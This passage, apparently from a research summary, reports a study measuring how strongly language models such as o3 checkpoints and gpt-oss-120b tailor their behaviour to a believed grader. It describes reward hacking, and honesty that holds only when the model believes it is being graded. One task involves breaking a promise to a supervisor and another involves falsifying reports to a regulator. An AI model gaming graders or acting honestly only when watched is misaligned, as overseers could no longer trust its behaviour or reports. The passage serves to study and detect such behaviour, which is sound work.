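If the first copy uses the feature in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Højmark and colleagues tested several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On harmless choices of coding style, the grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

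The researchers checked the measure on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. For one style choice, gpt-oss-120b's average gap rose from 33 to 86 points after that training. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

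The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, so a gap above zero does not show that a model is hacking. Comparisons between versions of the same model are easier to interpret. The method also tests copies trained further on invented documents, and that training may have changed more than the intended belief. The checks used coding style, so they give less assurance about morally significant behaviour.

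The researchers extended the test to honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Some of the invented documents described graders that reward honesty and OpenAI leaders who prefer finishing the task at any cost, while others described the reverse. The early version of o3 behaved much the same whichever it believed, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on that belief.

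A model may therefore behave honestly in such a test because it believes the grader rewards honesty. This would not be an exploit, since an honest answer can be what the developer wants, but the honesty might not last if the model came to believe that nobody was grading it.
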